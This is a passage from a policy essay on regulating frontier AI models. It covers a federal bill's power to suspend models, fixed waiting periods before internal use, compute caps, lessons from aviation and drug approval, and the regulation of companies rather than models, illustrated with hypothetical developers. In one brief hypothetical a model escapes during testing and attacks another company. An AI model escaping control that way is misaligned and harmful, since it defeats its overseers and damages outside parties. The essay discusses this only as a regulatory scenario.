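The definition can also excuse a developer from making a cheap repair. If Alder could halve the 1 percent risk by spending $50 million on its monitoring program, it would prevent $2.5 billion in expected losses. The definition doesn't require this repair because the benefits already outweigh the risk. A better standard would also make Alder adopt any safeguard that clearly prevents more harm than it costs.

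A bad assessment would not automatically stop a launch. The evaluator would recommend corrections, and a new under secretary for AI security would make rules on when they become compulsory. If the evaluator found an "imminent catastrophic risk", it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary.

#### The power to suspend a model

The commerce secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. The *Section-by-Section Summary* describes two kinds of order. A provisional order needs only a preliminary finding and expires after 45 days. A final order needs a written finding and expires after 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only with a new finding. Every order must state the conditions for lifting it, so the developer knows how to get it lifted. The developer can ask for a quick hearing, where the secretary has to justify the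 order, and can then go to court. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day for each violation.

This sequence protects the public better than Anthropic's leaked bill, because the government can act before a judge rules. But the act only gives the government an emergency power to stop Alder, which still needs no permission to launch.

How often the government could use the brake depends on what "imminent" means. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of causing certain disasters. Read literally, the definition requires the risk to exist now, even if the disaster may be years away, so the secretary could act against Alder before launch. But a court that gave "imminent" its ordinary meaning would probably require the disaster itself to be close. Congress could add a sentence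 to the bill saying which reading it intends.

The bill covers some dangers that California's law leaves out. Those dangers include help with a "cyber weapon", so Alder could no longer ignore a criminal who directs its model during a break-in, provided the potential damage was large enough. A loss of control is reportable even if nobody is killed or injured. If Alder's model escaped during a test and attacked another company, Alder would probably have to tell the government within 72 hours, whereas California's government might never learn of it.

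In exchange, states could not impose new duties on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports. The bill would replace most of what California, New York and Illinois require, and state attorneys general could help enforce the bill. Under its June framework, Anthropic would accept such a trade only if the federal law were at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures.

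The bill had not become law by early December, when Congress was considering a revised version. Any bill not passed before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and Democrats will then control both chambers. Their leaders have promised to act on AI, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto whatever they passed.

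### A fixed wait before internal use

A gate gives Alder a reason to finish testing quickly, because finishing sooner lets it launch sooner. A fixed waiting period removes that reason. If the law makes Alder wait 60 days whatever the test results, finishing on day 10 doesn't let it launch any earlier.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, sets out a detailed version. Alder would send an auditor a hash, the short code that identifies an exact set of weights. Until a set number of days had passed, Alder could use that version of the model only for safety testing. The wait would start at ten days and might rise to 90, because some problems in more capable models take longer to appear. It would apply to any family of models substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait. In an emergency, the auditor could release one version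 early to deal with a specific incident.

Alder can't shorten the wait by improving its score, because no score ends it. It could argue that its new model isn't substantially more capable than the old one, and annawang would penalise a developer that was wrong about this. But Alder could also run a few easy tests in the first week and leave the model idle for the rest of the wait. It could even find a serious flaw and still start using the model on the day the wait ended. A useful waiting rule must therefore require the developer to do the testing and give somebody the power to extend the wait if the results are bad.

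The length of the testing period also has to match the work. miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, cites the EU's Code of Practice, under which at least 20 business days is appropriate for testing most serious risks. METR got access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release, apparently the longest documented period among recent models, and spent three of those weeks evaluating it.

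By that standard, Anthropic's own wait is short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes the company's commitment not to use a model that advances the frontier for research on improving later models during the first 14 days after it finishes training the model. That is ten business days, half what the EU's code suggests. The commitment wouldn't stop Anthropic from giving the model other work during that time, whereas annawang's rule would keep Alder's engineers from letting an untested model maintain the company's network.

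Häggström finds a 14-day wait almost indescribably inadequate. Anthropic calls the wait an experiment, and it could get longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei has proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days for legislation.

#### How much a wait slows development

A 60-day wait would help testing more than it would slow the AI race. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the proposal's effect using a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. Both delays are shorter than the year or two that Amodei had described as valuable in an earlier essay.

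The effect is small because researchers can keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. Under annawang's rule, for example, Alder could keep training and file a new version every day, so after the first 60 days its staff would always have a version exactly 60 days old. Gould and Bostock's figures depend on the forecasting model's assumptions, but this part of the reasoning would hold under many other assumptions.

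Legislators could also cap the share of computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) tentatively judge such a cap about as good as a deployment delay, or slightly better. Ignoring politics, they would combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately and a delay has more effect in the long run.

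#### Whether to release the model during the wait

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel supports Amodei's waiting period but wants to change what happens during it. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) proposes that no company may use a model to build its successor until the public has had access to the model for at least 90 days. Outsiders could then discover problems the company had missed. Patel also fears that leading companies will otherwise stop releasing their best models, because a launch takes effort they could spend on building the next one.

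One objection is that some models are too dangerous to release. Patel answers that a company that can't trust its safeguards to withstand public use has even less reason to trust the model to build a more powerful one. This is persuasive if the danger lies in the model's own behaviour, but weaker for Alder, who worries mainly about criminals. A few vetted engineers won't try 500 ways of getting the model to attack a hospital, so a model that is unsafe to sell may still be fairly safe for them to use.

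Even so, delaying only the public release can leave outsiders knowing less about the models that matter most. AI Futures Project's *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against delaying release without also delaying development and internal use. If a gate held Alder's model back for six months while Alder used it to build the next one, the public would be nominally protected from that model but would know nothing about its successor. Requiring the wait before internal use avoids this problem without requiring Alder to give criminals access.

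### What aircraft and drugs can teach

Aviation regulators already combine results with process, because testing alone can't show the level of safety they require. A failure that could destroy an airliner should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, showing this through test flights would take 3 billion hours without such a failure, or more than 340,000 years for one aircraft flying nonstop. Regulators therefore also examine how the manufacturer designed and checked each system. Software whose failure could bring down the aircraft has to go through the most demanding process.

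An AI regulator has the same difficulty with rare disasters. Evidence that Alder followed a careful process would be worth having, but it would support a much weaker conclusion about how the model will behave than similar evidence does for aircraft software. Aviation engineers can trace a requirement to particular lines of code and to the tests that check them, but nobody can do this for the billions of numbers inside Alder's model.

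The Boeing 737 MAX shows that even a mature certification system can fail. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's employees do much of the certification work. During development, Boeing expanded the range of conditions in which an automatic system could push the aircraft's nose down, and officials responsible for pilot training did not know the full extent of the change. The system contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. Regulators then grounded the aircraft around the world, but no AI regulator could stop all use of a model whose weights had been published.

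Drug approval also depends on process duties, although it looks more like a pure gate. American regulators can stop an unsafe trial before it begins, inspect the factories that make the drug and require reports of side effects after it goes on sale.

Carpenter and Ezell's *An FDA for AI?* (2024) asks whether this system would suit frontier models. They call it approval regulation, in which government permission depends on required experiments, and they find several places where the fit is poor:

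- The product is hard to define. A drug is a fixed substance at a stated dose, but Alder's product includes a model, a monitoring program and whatever tools customers add.
- Regulators may not know what harms to look for or how likely they are, so they can't easily decide which experiments to require.
- The harm may spread. A bad drug mostly injures the people who take it, while Alder's model could injure patients at a hospital that never bought it.
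- Several companies may share responsibility, as when Cedar adapts Alder's model for hospitals.

One of these difficulties strengthens the case for approval. If harm can spread to people who never chose the risk, the public has more reason to want a decision before launch. The others are reasons to approve the model together with its safeguards and permitted uses, and to review the approval when any of these changes. Carpenter and Ezell don't rule out approval, and think that better tests and experience with other forms of AI regulation could overcome some of the problems.

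### Regulating companies instead of models

If the product is so hard to define, the law could supervise the company that makes it. Ball and Ramakrishnan's *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) argues for this approach. (Ball is the analyst who saw SB 53's lack of prescription as a strength.) They would apply the law to companies that spend heavily on AI research and development, perhaps $1 billion a year, rather than to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power.

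They argue partly that the computing power used to train a model is a weak measure of how dangerous it is. Developers can also make a model more capable by giving it more computing power while it answers, so a model below the threshold may be more dangerous than one above it. Many risks also come from what a company does across all its models, such as how it protects their weights or lets the models do research. Bank supervisors similarly examine how a bank manages its risks instead of approving every loan.

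This approach suits dangers that a test of a finished model would miss. For example, a supervisor could ask why Alder monitors only half the places where its staff use the model, whichever version they use. The approach would also avoid burdening small companies that build harmless products.

Supervising a company isn't enough to decide whether a particular model should go on sale. Alder might have excellent security and careful managers but still build a model whose safeguards stop only 97 percent of attacks. Spending is also a poor guide to danger if a smaller company can copy a larger one's methods cheaply. If Birch spent $200 million in total and published the weights of a model as good at hacking as Alder's, a law that applied only to companies spending more than $1 billion a year would not cover Birch.

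The FRONTIER Act combines the two approaches. Its emergency orders can apply to any company whose model took more than 10^26 operations to train, however little the company spends. They couldn't apply to Birch if it trained its model with half that many operations. The act would let officials raise the computing threshold but not lower it, even though developers keep finding ways to achieve the same ability with less computing power. Anthropic's June framework suggests that a threshold based on capability may become necessary. A law could use spending to decide which companies need continuous supervision, and dangerous ability to decide which models the government can stop. Birch would then avoid the annual audit, but it still couldn't release its hacking model until the safeguards were good enough.
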